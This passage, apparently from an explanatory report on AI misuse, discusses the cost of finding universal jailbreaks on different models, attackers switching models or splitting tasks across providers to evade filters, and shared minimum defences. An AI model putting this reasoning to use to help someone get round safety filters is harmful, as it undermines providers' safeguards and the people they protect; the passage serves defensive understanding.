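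FAR.AI's cost figures suggest that attackers have good reason to compare models. Finding at least one universal jailbreak cost $58 on one model, while none was found on another for an estimated $14,000. But FAR.AI didn't measure the accuracy of the answers, so the model that was cheaper to jailbreak may also be less useful to an attacker.

Switching also takes the attacker time, and every blocked request gives the first company a chance to notice the account. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this as a race between finding a weaker model and either giving up or getting caught. A strong filter can make it more likely that the attacker gives up or gets caught first, even if it doesn't make the attack impossible.

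Some attackers use several models from the start, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that they may use different ones at different points in their work. Each company then sees only part of the project, as when a task is split among models, and its failure rate may look reassuringly low. Companies can learn more by sharing what they find, which is one reason OpenAI gives for publishing its threat reports.

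The bank's filter hasn't failed if a customer takes her tax question elsewhere, because the rule covers only what the bank's own assistant tells her. For dangerous subjects, FAR.AI argues that every leading developer should meet the same minimum standard, using defences that others already use in production. That would remove attackers' easiest options among hosted models, but it would not affect uncensored models that attackers run on their own computers, where no company can put a filter between the user and the answer.
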